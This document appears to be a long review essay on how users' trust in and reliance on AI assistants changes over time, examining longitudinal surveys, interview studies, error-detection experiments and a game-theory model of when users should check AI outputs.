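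In this model, design features such as appearance and communication style affect trust only if they change how well people think the system performs. That fits Gulati and Oliver's point about fluency, because users take good prose as evidence of competence. It fits less well with their claim about empathy, which can make a chatbot seem caring without making it seem more accurate.

Some recent work on human-AI collaboration uses four stages: dispositional trust before any contact, initial trust at the first encounter, ongoing trust during a task, and post-task trust afterwards. The last three are points in time. Dispositional trust comes first but continues after the others begin, so it is better described as a source of trust. The stages distinguish when trust is measured, but not what it is based on. A user could go through the whole sequence in twenty minutes and trust the system for the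 same reason throughout.

Trust can also rise and fall within one of these periods. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) measured drivers' trust repeatedly during a simulated automated drive. According to Lee's summary, trust kept rising while the automation worked, and a request for the driver to take over lowered it only briefly.

Muir, like Lewicki and Bunker, claimed that the basis of trust changes in a particular order as a relationship develops. An influential 2004 model by John Lee and Katrina See gives reason to doubt that order for machines. As McGrath and colleagues explain, the model replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers intended). A user can learn about these in any order. Someone who reads a company's description of its assistant learns about its purpose first, while someone who sees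 a friend use it first learns about its performance. Users probably form Muir's three beliefs in any order too, with the information they get first having the most influence at the start.

### Matching the stages to an AI assistant

Suppose a freelance translator starts using an AI assistant for first drafts. She works out that it saves her two hours a day and that a wrong term in a contract could lose her a client. She uses it for brochures, translates contracts without it, and pays monthly so that she can cancel.

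This is calculation, and it closely resembles the architect comparing quotes. But the architect's calculus-based trust also depended on what the builder stood to lose, and an assistant that mistranslates a clause loses no fee and no standing among other translators. Any deterrence works on the company behind it, which can lose customers or face a lawsuit but may never hear about one bad clause. The translator is judging how useful a product is, with less protection than the architect had.

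Knowledge-based trust is the easiest stage to match in machines. After six months, she knows that the assistant handles idioms well, slips between formal and informal German, and invents references to European regulations. She can predict where it will go wrong and check those places. Knowing an assistant's weakness can make it easier to work with, just as knowing about the late plastering made the builder easier to work with.

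However, this knowledge can go out of date without the translator noticing. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that companies update their models silently, and that an assistant with memory adapts to its user, so the chatbot in her five-hundredth conversation is meaningfully different from the one in her tenth. People change too, but an experienced builder doesn't forget overnight how to fit a window. The translator may need to test her assistant again after each update, but she may not know when one has happened.

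It is also unclear how widely the translator's knowledge of the assistant applies. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. An operator could see that the pump and the heater were separate. The translator uses a single chat window for idioms, invoices and tax questions, so she can't see whether an assistant that is good at German is also likely to be good at arithmetic.

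It is harder to find an equivalent of identification in trust in machines. She would show it if she let the assistant answer a client's complaint in her name without reading the reply, because she believed it cared about accuracy and her clients as much as she did. Liking its manner, using it every day, or letting it reply because she was in a hurry would not count.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, describe something close to this at the highest level of human-AI teamwork, where people and AI systems share authority and develop common norms and values over a long period. But Gao and colleagues also want people to make the final decision on critical matters. A user who does so doesn't give the AI the freedom that the architect gave the builder over the insulation.

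Also, when two people share values, both hold them, whereas an assistant may only appear to care. Gulati and Oliver compare chatbots to skilled salespeople, who seem attentive while pursuing their employer's goals. Personalisation adds a further problem. If the assistant has adapted to the translator's past messages, it may largely be repeating her own opinion when it seems to agree with her about what makes a good translation.

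Users can still identify with an assistant. Identification is a belief the user holds, and it doesn't have to be mutual. Football fans, for example, identify with clubs where nobody knows them. What the assistant lacks may make the belief mistaken, but the belief can still affect how the user reacts to errors.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. This distinction would hardly have mattered for a pump, because the designer and the operator both wanted pasteurised milk. But the translator's interests may differ from the company's, for instance if the company starts putting advertising into answers, a possibility Gulati and Oliver raise. She could have knowledge-based trust in the assistant's German but only calculus-based trust in the company, and a single rating of "trust in the assistant" would combine the two.

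Since 2025, researchers have mostly explained why the older models may not fit chatbots. Ethnographic work has also challenged Muir's account, but nobody seems to have repeated the milk plant test with a language model. The closest evidence comes from De Duro and colleagues' scale of closeness and reliance, but a single survey can't show whether people felt close to a chatbot before or after they began to rely on it.

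## How do trust and use change over weeks and months?

Researchers have to question or observe the same people more than once to find out whether closeness to a chatbot or reliance on it comes first, and few have done so. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, notes a lack of long-term studies of how trust develops after prolonged use. In some of the existing studies, researchers ask people about trust. In others they ask about closeness or willingness to hand over tasks, and in a few they only record what people use an assistant for.

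The largest long-term study suggests that trust in assistants does not develop through Lewicki and Bunker's stages. If it did, people who keep using an assistant should become more willing to delegate to it, and a few should start to treat it as more than a tool, but the findings point in the opposite direction on both.

### Willingness to delegate over ten months

The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, surveyed Americans six times, about every two months, between September 2024 and July 2025. It began with 1,007 people, most of whom already used AI. For the sixth wave, Ehrhardt reports 434 participants in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, while Henestrosa (2025) reports 514 in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*. The counts probably differ because the two papers excluded people on different grounds, but in both, roughly half the original participants were missing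 from the sample by then.

In the first wave, participants said how much AI help they would want with eight personal and professional writing tasks. Luther and Kimmerle found in *Handing over the Pen?* that people who considered AI more trustworthy or more humanlike were willing to delegate more. Thinking it intelligent or seeing it as a "social actor" instead of a tool made no significant difference.

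In *From Tools to Companions?*, Luther and Sarigül report that fewer people saw their assistant as a social actor as the months passed and more called it a tool, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Intention to use AI started high and then declined, apart from a small upturn. Whether people saw the assistant as a tool or a social actor also had no effect on how close they felt to it. These results fit poorly with any model in which trust ends in identification, because someone who believes an assistant shares their values is unlikely to call it a tool.

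Part of the decline in intention may come from how IWM recruited people. It excluded non-users who had no intention of trying AI, so some participants joined when their intention was temporarily high. Intention varies from month to month, and a group chosen at a high point will usually score lower next time even if nothing has happened. But most of that drop should appear by the second survey, so it would not explain a decline that continued for months.

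The evidence that people also became less willing to delegate tasks and disclose information comes second-hand from WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a podcast summary of a six-wave study of more than 1,000 Americans over ten months. The summary doesn't name IWM, but the design matches IWM's study, and IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* also set out to examine willingness to delegate and disclose.

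According to WRKdefined, willingness fell most for personally meaningful activities and stayed fairly stable for professional writing. People who trusted AI more, viewed it more positively or saw it as more humanlike were consistently more willing to delegate and disclose. WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration. That is possible, but checking it requires knowing how reliable the assistants were, and AI models improved over those ten months. Someone may also stop asking an assistant to write birthday letters because a friend was hurt to find out, even if the letters were good.

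The professional results fit knowledge-based trust a little better. People may have worked out early which work tasks an assistant could do and then kept giving it those tasks. But their willingness would also have stayed stable if they had learned nothing.

Ehrhardt planned to compare each person's answers in the same panel with that person's own average over the six waves. The aim was to test whether someone who finds an assistant less useful than usual in January trusts it less in March, and whether a loss of usefulness lowers trust by more than an equal gain raises it. The conference abstract describes these tests but gives no results.

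In *Tool or Social Actor?*, Klein and Utz surveyed active users in four waves (617 people at the first and 485 at the last). Within each wave, seeing AI as a social actor was linked to how credible people found it, through enjoyment, perceived intelligence and a sense that somebody was there. They found no support for this chain in changes within the same person over time. This matters for stage models, which describe how one person's trust changes. Users who feel close to an assistant may have differed from other users before any of them started using it.

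### Dependence can rise while feelings fade

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) tracked 114 people at three points over more than a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.33 and then to 6.87. The first increase could have been chance (q = .084 after correction for multiple tests), but the overall rise was clear, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual changes. Meanwhile, their stated motivation to use AI fell, and both their positive and negative attitudes towards it weakened.

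This looks more like habit than a deepening relationship. A person who moves towards identification should feel more warmly about the other party, but these people came to feel less of anything. Someone may depend on an assistant as a commuter depends on a train line, without growing fonder or more afraid of it. But people rated their own dependence, so the ratings could also have risen because they became more worried about dependence and started noticing it in themselves.

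*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that subjective personal questions to language models, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner, became more common between 2023 and 2026. The study analysed 68,000 prompts from two public collections of conversations and another 140,000 that 52 volunteers donated from their own histories. The volunteers often hadn't realised how often they asked such questions, and were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis.

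Stated willingness to hand over personal matters may have fallen in surveys while logs showed people doing more of it. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the IWM panel's questions were at least partly about writing, and a person may refuse to let AI write a letter to their sister but still ask it whether to send one. The volunteers were also a small group who agreed to share private conversations, and the public collections may contain different people in different years. Still, a fall in stated willingness is weak evidence that people delegate less.

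### The first weeks of use

In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) surveyed 27 people over four weeks about My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat. Participants described their experience in words, so the study can show what they thought affected their trust but not how large each effect was.

Users' trust in the chatbot depended on what it seemed able to do, how it talked, how human it seemed, and how open it was about itself. It also depended on their privacy concerns and their trust in Snapchat. Over the month, they changed their expectations, got better at writing prompts, and decided when to rely on the chatbot. Fluent conversation kept them engaged, but they could trust the chatbot less if it seemed too human.

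Of the long-term studies, this one best matches knowledge-based trust, since people learned what the chatbot was good for and adjusted what they asked of it. But users who write better prompts also get better answers, so their trust may rise because they have become more skilled, even if they have learned nothing new about the chatbot.

Users' earlier opinions of Snapchat make the stages harder to apply. Many of these people would have known the company for years before My AI appeared, so they may have begun the first conversation already trusting or suspicious. This supports the distinction Manzini and colleagues draw between trusting an assistant and trusting its developer.

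A 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, followed people under more controlled conditions. In one experiment, participants planned deliveries with advice from an AI in four sessions over two weeks. The researcher varied how well the AI performed, how the instructions described it and how uncertain the task was. The thesis also used a repeated legal task and interviews with logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years.

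Trust and reliance developed along different paths in these studies. Some early experiences anchored people's behavior, so they kept relying too much or too little on the AI for a while after its performance had changed. People also became more tolerant of errors as they got to know the system, though according to the thesis, this tolerance was not always appropriate.

Tolerance could reflect the stage model's knowledge-based trust, if people had learned which errors to expect and how to work around them, as the architect did with the late plastering. It could equally mean that they had stopped caring. And if reliance and trust change separately, researchers can't conclude that a user has reached a later stage of trust just because the user hands over more work each week.

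Closeness may develop in even less time. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, chatbots such as Replika that people use for friendship or romance. Then 110 of them talked to a plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks and answered questions after each conversation. About 76% stayed to the end. At first, participants rated Study Bot quite differently from their own companion, but the ratings began to converge from the third week.

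If closeness can form within three conversations, it does not require months of accumulated knowledge, which would contradict Lewicki and Bunker's order. However, everyone in the study already had an AI companion, and how they saw that companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot. They may have carried a familiar kind of relationship over to the new chatbot. The study can't show how long the first such relationship took to form. It also measured feelings such as mutual awareness, disclosure and attachment, but not trust.

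Averages can hide people changing in opposite directions. A study of 875 store managers examined how their willingness to delegate to an AI system changed as they worked with it. It used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that treats willingness as a state that can't be observed directly. The method uses managers' actions to estimate which state each one is probably in and how likely each is to move to another.

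Managers who recognised what the AI could do were highly willing to delegate and appeared to work with it more over time, while others appeared to reduce its role. The researchers describe a feedback loop in which a manager's view of the AI's performance affects how much they delegate, which in turn affects how they judge it. A manager who stops using the system would see little of its later performance, so a bad first impression could last. The willing managers also tended to perform better at their jobs, although this may be because good managers are quicker to spot a useful system.

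Learning from performance is part of knowledge-based trust, but here it led to two outcomes. If half the managers raised their delegation by 20 points and half cut it by 20, the average would not move. Similarly, the decline in the IWM panel could hide a small group who delegated more every month. Lewicki and Bunker expected only a few relationships to reach identification-based trust, so a falling average does not rule it out. To find such people, researchers would need to publish each person's path as well as the averages.

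### Perceived agency as an alternative to trust

Some people keep using an assistant after it has let them down badly, and a few of them say they never trusted it. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that trust is the wrong explanation for this continued use. They studied 51 people, most of whom mainly used ChatGPT, in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025.

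Participants first recorded videos about three notable experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work, and often went through their recent chatbot conversations with them. In each country, four participants did another interview with a friend or relative, and four people gave a follow-up interview later. The researchers describe all 51 participants as daily users, but a few may have used AI less often, because only people recruited directly had to use a chatbot every day and at least one of the friends also has a participant number.

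Rhonda, a business owner in New York, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry but never considered giving up the chatbot. She credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, which mattered much more to her than the evening she lost.

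Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and discovered only after a long conversation that it had made up a key figure. He laughed about it afterwards and told the interviewers, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Beacock and colleagues explain such cases by *perceived agency*, a person's sense of being able to act and shape their own life. Participants said AI helped them get tasks done, think clearly, manage their feelings and deal with other people. Fewer said it helped them cope with institutions, such as the clinicians treating a child. On this account, people who feel these gains weigh them against the harm a mistake would likely cause, and they think more about what they can newly do than about whether the AI is reliable.

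The researchers contrast their findings with Muir's model, in which trust builds gradually as a machine performs well. They describe large early surges of appreciation and use, which seemed to make users' opinion of the assistant resistant to later failures.

People with unpredictable lives used AI for more sensitive matters and reported larger gains. Angela, who had recently lost a parent and had several jobs, called her chatbot a nutritionist, an adviser and a "big sister". Nathan, a teacher with plenty of friends and interests, used AI for lesson plans and emails and regarded it strictly as a tool. People's confidence in their own judgement also affected how they responded when ChatGPT got stuck. Teddy, a confident salesman, switched to DeepSeek, while Lila, who had long doubted herself, kept revising the same email and blamed herself for the wasted time.

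Isaac, a young man in the semiconductor industry, used AI often but said it had no effect on his sense of agency, because he had always felt capable. So perceived agency can't be the whole reason people keep using an assistant. Isaac may just have found it a convenient way to look things up.

#### How far is this an alternative?

Weighing gains against the harm errors could do is close to what Lewicki and Bunker called calculus-based trust. Teddy said a small chance of error was acceptable when little depended on the answer, and the architect comparing quotes would have agreed. But the architect counted on the builder to do a proper job, whereas Sal expects the chatbot to be wrong sometimes and uses it anyway.

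The word "trust" is also hard to apply here. Sal denied trusting the chatbot, but he discussed an investment with it for some time before he noticed the false figure. Rhonda waited until the night before an important meeting because a chatbot told her that her slides were nearly ready. She was willing to be vulnerable, as in Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, and she presumably waited because she expected the slides to arrive. What people say about trust after a failure may be meant to save face. It may also be true of some tasks and not others.

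Some participants seemed to believe the assistant meant them well. Sheilagh, an early-career musician, said it felt as if the AI was "invested in my growth". Mayer and colleagues would call that a belief about benevolence, and it is closer to identification than anything in the IWM results. Her sense of agency might have grown because she trusted the AI's encouragement, in which case the two explanations would be compatible.

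The best evidence for keeping trust in the explanation comes from the studies that measured it. Luther and Kimmerle found that people who thought AI trustworthy were willing to delegate more writing to it, and WRKdefined reports that trust predicted both delegation and disclosure. Both findings concern what people said they would do, whereas Beacock and colleagues asked about past use. Perhaps trust affects how much people delegate and disclose, while perceived agency affects whether they use AI again at all. No study has tested this, but it would explain why both sets of results look convincing.

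Interviews with other long-term users produced different findings about errors. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a researcher interviewed sustained users of language models for an hour each between May and September 2025, asking for stories of how their trust had grown or worn away. Some had lost trust and given up because of the friction. Others kept going but changed which tasks they handed over. Since all were sustained users, those who gave up had presumably dropped a particular tool or use, not language models altogether.

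These users set limits in response to what they learned, as the translator does when she keeps contracts away from her assistant. Rhonda might have done the same without mentioning it. If she kept using AI every day but never again asked it for slides at short notice, both studies would be right. Beacock and colleagues say that many participants rejected the idea of reducing or changing their use because of errors, but that describes intentions. The researchers did not count what people delegated before and after a failure.

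#### What the interviews can't establish

The interviews took place over about four months, but most of the evidence about change comes from participants' memories. Nobody measured their appreciation in the first week of use. People who now love an assistant may remember the beginning as more exciting than it was, and people who tired of one after a month probably would not have volunteered. The early surge in appreciation is therefore plausible, but it could not be confirmed from these interviews.

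The gains are also participants' own perceptions. Angela credited AI with reversing her prediabetes and getting an abusive manager fired. It may have helped with both, but the researchers could not know what would have happened without it. They accept that some gains may be illusory, and several participants had the same worry. Travis, who was relieved to have help with data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum.

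Google's Jigsaw unit funded the study, and several of the authors work for Google, which makes one of the chatbots that participants used. The finding that users shrug off errors suits Google, since its chatbot makes errors. Still, the paper doesn't read like advertising, because it warns that feeling more capable may not make people more capable and reports that most participants were very sceptical of AI's effects on society.

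A better test would measure both trust and perceived agency in new users, wait until they notice the assistant making errors, and see which measure predicts who keeps using it. Random assignment would further help separate the effects of trust from those of perceived agency. A 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues showed that researchers can run a randomised study of extended chatbot use, although it mainly examined psychosocial effects.

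### How samples and upgrades can imitate a stage

Even careful repeated surveys can produce a pattern that looks like a stage when no individual has changed, most often because participants drop out. In the IWM panel, for example, the share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89% in Henestrosa's figures, which looks like steady adoption. The last two columns below convert those percentages into numbers of people.

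| Wave | Participants | Share using AI | Users | Non-users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,007 | 76.07% | 766 | 241 |
| 2 | 768 | 80.34% | 617 | 151 |
| 3 | 658 | 82.83% | 545 | 113 |
| 4 | 611 | 82.49% | 504 | 107 |
| 5 | 564 | 85.99% | 485 | 79 |
| 6 | 514 | 89.30% | 459 | 55 |

The number of users fell by 307. If nobody started or stopped using AI, then 60% of users stayed in the panel but only 23% of non-users did, perhaps because non-users lost interest in answering questions about something they didn't use. If users and non-users instead dropped out at the same rate, about 123 non-users would have remained at the sixth wave. There were only 55, so about 68 people must have started using AI. The totals are consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing between them would require the individual records.

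The people who stayed also differed from those who left. Average education and income were both slightly lower at the end than at the start, and the average age had risen by 1.7 years, though only ten months had passed. The panel also could not replace dropouts with newcomers, since participants in Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* were told they had been invited because they took part in all four earlier surveys.

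However, drop-out probably doesn't explain why intention to use AI fell. If non-users were leaving the study faster than users, or taking up AI, average intention among those who remained should have risen. In that case, the decline may understate how much individual people's intention fell.

New participants can cause the opposite problem. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, and every participant in the third wave used ChatGPT. By then, the most common way of solving a problem was to think first, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work further on the answer. The share who reported this approach rose from 14.3% to 39.1%.

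Those percentages correspond to 11 of 21 daily users at the start and 22 of 23 at the end. Some people left between the waves and others joined, so the change could reflect who answered. A third survey about AI may well attract people who use it every day. The researchers call the study a pilot and ran no significance tests.

Their accuracy finding has a similar weakness. Participants got 95.2% of answers right on the simplest of four problems and 47.8% on the hardest. With groups this small, 95.2% must be 20 out of 21 and 47.8% must be 11 out of 23, so the two figures may not describe the same group of people. The lower score probably does reflect a harder problem, but this pilot can't show how any one person's use or judgement developed.

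#### When the assistant changes

The assistant may also change during a study. IWM asked people about their favourite assistant at each wave, and a person could name the same one six times even if the company had replaced the underlying model. If an upgrade in March improves the answers, everyone may delegate more in April, and the results would look as though their trust had grown through experience with the assistant.

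An upgrade can also hide a stage. A user may have learned over three months not to ask for legal references, and then a new model gets them right. If the user notices the improvement and starts asking for them again, it looks as if they have forgotten what they learned.

IWM timed its panel around a product launch, choosing American participants because Apple was due to release its own AI features in the United States that autumn. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, date the first wave to 3 September 2024 and the second to November. Any change between the two could come from two more months of experience or from the excitement around Apple's launch. Cheng and colleagues also found that the models' own behaviour was one of the things that led people to ask them personal questions.

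#### When only the enthusiasts remain

Studies of heavy users miss the people who have already quit. Suppose 100 people start using an assistant in January, and a serious error in March drives 40 of them away. A researcher who recruits daily users in June can reach only the other 60, who will truthfully say that errors did not put them off. The researcher might wrongly conclude that experience made these users more forgiving.

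The main difficulty with the resistance to failure that Beacock and colleagues describe is that their sample can't show how many people an early failure had already driven away. They deliberately recruited people who had built AI into their daily lives, because they wanted to study the effects of prolonged use. Hwang and colleagues have a similar problem, since people who tried a companion chatbot and disliked it would not have been in their sample.

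One partial remedy is to compare people who started at different times. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), Microsoft researchers' analysis of conversation logs, grouped users by start date. If people who began in January and people who began in June both delegate more after their third month, experience is the likely cause. If both groups change in September, the cause is more likely to be an upgrade.

This works for sudden changes but not for steady ones, because the calendar month always equals the starting month plus the months of use. Suppose willingness to delegate = *a* × months of use + *b* × calendar month + *c* × starting month. Adding 1 to both *a* and *c* and subtracting 1 from *b* gives the same predictions. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data whether people grow more willing because of experience or because the models steadily improve, unless they assume the size of one of the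 three effects or learn it another way. They could keep some participants on an unchanged version of the assistant for the whole study. Any trend in that group could not come from better models, although news about AI might still affect it.

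## Do users notice when an assistant is wrong?

If someone trusts an assistant as much as before after it has made ten mistakes, they may have noticed all ten and discounted them, or they may not have noticed any.

In an invented example, an assistant gives a user 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. She checks a random 20% of the answers and catches 80% of the errors in those she checks, so on average she catches 10 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 1.6 errors. The assistant seems good, so her trust grows and she starts checking only 5% of its answers. If the next 100 answers also contain 10 errors, she catches 10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.4 on average, and the chance that she catches none rises from about 17% to 66%.

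The assistant hasn't improved, but because she trusts it more, she has lost three-quarters of the evidence that could have lowered her trust. It could even get worse without her noticing. If it made 20 errors in the second hundred, she would see 0.8 on average, half as many as before. She can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to lower her trust after an error she has seen, but she can't update on errors she never saw.

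Whether this misleads her depends on how she counts. If she divides the errors she finds by the answers she checks, she gets 8% both times (1.6 out of 20, then 0.4 out of 5). That is close to the true 10%, although five answers are too few for a reliable estimate. If she treats every answer she didn't check as correct, her estimate falls from 1.6% to 0.4%. Few people keep a tally, and someone who says "it has hardly ever let me down" is probably counting unchecked answers as correct.

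### How often people check

Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, had 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT. Each completed three tasks using data on films or cars, for a total of 60 sessions and 178 charts. Of these, 42 were unusable or hard to use, and ChatGPT's interpretations of 33 had problems.

Eight of the 20 participants voiced doubts about ChatGPT. One said that it could "always get small things wrong, or pretty big things wrong". Yet the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data in 60 sessions, mostly by asking ChatGPT itself how it had done a calculation. They counted only what people typed, so they would have missed anyone who silently compared a chart with the spreadsheet. But participants also reported little intention to verify (2.9 out of 5) and fairly high confidence in the results (3.7).

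Participants reacted to faults they could see. They tried 16 times to tidy up cluttered charts, though 11 attempts failed. A questionable calculation is much harder to see. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings over time, but the trends ran in opposite directions because ChatGPT had averaged the films' figures in one chart and added them up in the other. Each participant saw only one chart, and nothing about it looked wrong.

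Several people also took a clear chart as a sign that ChatGPT was reliable. One of them praised charts that averaged 2.4 design flaws. Little depended on the charts, so people might check more carefully if their boss were going to use them, but that would help only if they knew what to look for.

Reading the task material before asking the assistant may help users notice its errors. Liu and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's output. In the summary and travel tasks, some of the users who kept few of these errors had started by reading the task page on their own, while none of those who kept many had. Some of these careful users said they had a rough answer in mind before they turned to the chatbot, which gives a user something to compare its answer with. However, people who work this way may be more careful in general, which could also explain why they kept fewer errors.

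Questioning the chatbot didn't help in that study, because the researchers had instructed it to stick to its errors and justify them. Ordinary assistants sometimes do the opposite and abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check an answer.

### Errors with the correct manual in view

People can miss an assistant's errors even when a correct source is close at hand. For a master's thesis in Vienna, *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) had 18 people operate a juice-mixing machine in three tasks while wearing an augmented-reality headset, which displays images over the wearer's view of the room. The headset showed a PDF manual that was always right and a chat window with an AI assistant. Three of the assistant's 16 steps were wrong in the first task, and it made no errors in the other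 two.

Eleven of the 18 followed at least one wrong instruction, and four of them followed all three. Average trust, on a five-point scale, changed as follows:

| Group | Before | After task 1 (three errors) | After task 2 | After task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed at least one error (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Followed none (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |

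Trust fell by 0.8 points among people who avoided the errors and by 0.2 among those who followed them, as we would expect if the first group had noticed the errors and many in the second had not. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = .13), and Rejc sorted people by what they did, not by what they noticed. Someone could have avoided a wrong step by luck, or followed one and noticed the mistake later.

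People who trusted the assistant more after the first task had followed more of its errors (rank correlation .59). Rejc takes this to mean that trusting users are more likely to follow bad advice. But people rated their trust after the errors, and the two groups had started with similar levels of trust. The correlation could equally have arisen because catching the errors lowered people's trust.

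The eye-tracking results support part of the invented example. Over the three tasks, people who trusted the assistant more spent more time looking at the chat window and less at the manual (correlations of .33 and −.33), so they may have been checking less. However, the correlations seem to include each person three times, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The results don't show that looking at the manual helped people catch errors. In the first task, the number of errors people followed was unrelated to how long they looked at either source. Those who followed errors looked at the manual for longer on average, about 5.6 minutes compared with 4.8 for those who didn't. They may have read it without comparing it with the assistant's instructions, or turned to it for help after a step went wrong.

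### When is it worth checking?

People may have good reason to check an assistant's answers only rarely, because checking takes time and most answers may be fine. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) used game theory in *Trust or Check?* to work out when checking is worthwhile. They define trust as a behaviour, checking less often, whereas Mayer and colleagues describe it as a willingness to be vulnerable.

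Their model pairs a user with a developer for a number of rounds. The developer makes either safe or unsafe AI, and the user follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
| --- | --- |
| Always use | Uses the AI every round and never checks |
| Never use | Avoids it altogether |
| Tit for tat | Starts by using it, checks every round, and stops if it proves unsafe |
| Trust after good behaviour | Plays tit for tat until several safe rounds in a row, then keeps using it and checks only occasionally |
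| Distrust after bad behaviour | Plays tit for tat until several unsafe rounds in a row, then stays away and checks only occasionally |

Let *b* be the value to the user of one round with safe AI, and *ε* the cost of one check. With a safe developer, a user who never checks gets *b* per round, and a tit-for-tat user gets *b* − *ε*. A user who checks for the first *θ* of *r* rounds, and after that with probability *p*, gets

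*b* − *ε*[*θ* + (*r* − *θ*)*p*]/*r*.

The simulations use *b* = 4, *r* = 10, *θ* = 3 and *p* = 0.25. If each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.5, these three users get 4, 3.5 and about 3.76 per round. So a user whose developer is safe does best by never checking.

In the same simulations, a user who never checks an unsafe AI loses 0.8 per round. A tit-for-tat user stops using it after one bad round and loses an average of 0.08 per round, not counting the checks they keep making. With these numbers, checking every round is better than using the AI without checking, as long as each check lowers the user's payoff by less than 0.72. Never using the AI would be better still, but the user can't know that in advance.

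Developers in the model earn 4 per round when someone uses their product. Safety costs them 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe AI is 0.1. If users never check, a developer earns 3.5 by being safe and 3.9 by being unsafe. If users play tit for tat, they leave an unsafe developer after the first round, and its earnings fall to 0.39. Users who check therefore give developers a reason to make their AI safe, which also protects users who don't check.

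Users and developers in the model tend to copy whoever does best. When developers are safe, users who never check do best, so others copy them. Once few users check, unsafe AI becomes profitable. In the invented example, a user who trusted the assistant more saw fewer of its errors, but in the model developers also respond to the lack of checking by making worse products.

Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can last. If unsafe AI does net harm, developers may make it but nobody uses it. If it does users some good and the penalty for unsafe AI is smaller than the cost of safety, everyone may use it. If the penalty is larger than the cost of safety, developers make safe AI and everyone uses it.

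In that last outcome, users don't check at all because the penalty is enough to keep developers behaving safely. Checking matters more for whether developers start behaving safely, and for what happens when penalties are weak. In simulations with the weak penalty of 0.1, developers kept behaving safely when the cost of checking was low. When a check cost 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe behavior, and when it cost 1, most users eventually stopped using AI. In another version of the model, where users and developers learned by trial and error, safe behavior survived higher checking costs but still collapsed when a check cost 2.

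The model uses no data from real users, and it assumes that everyone in each population has the same costs and benefits. It also assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe, but the chart-makers looked at bad charts and missed the faults. A developer in the model is either safe or unsafe, while a real assistant gives mostly right answers and some wrong ones, so one successful check is weak evidence about the next answer.

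### What changes when people see the correct answer

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments with the same basic design, in which each participant had five conversations with an adviser. After each conversation, they told some participants the right answer so that they didn't have to check it themselves, and gave the others no feedback. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how often participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

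| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Never right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (123 students) | GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | GPT-4.5, conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5, conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
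| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 (263 adults online) | GPT-5, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Percentages from different experiments aren't directly comparable because the last question differed. In Experiments 1 and 2, students felt especially unsure about it. In Experiment 3, they had answered it correctly and were about 95% sure, so the adviser had to argue them out of a correct answer. In Experiment 4, people also felt confident, but their answers were as likely to be wrong as right.

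Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference to how often students followed it. In Experiment 2, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as often as one that had been right four times. Experiment 3 is better evidence because the researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. When students got feedback, the always-right model was 46 points more persuasive than the always-wrong one. When they didn't, the always-wrong model was slightly more persuasive, though that difference could easily be chance (p = .35).

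A good record also helped the one-line hints in Experiment 3, which named an answer without arguing for it. So people may learn that a source tends to be right without forming anything like a relationship with it.

#### Does trust start high?

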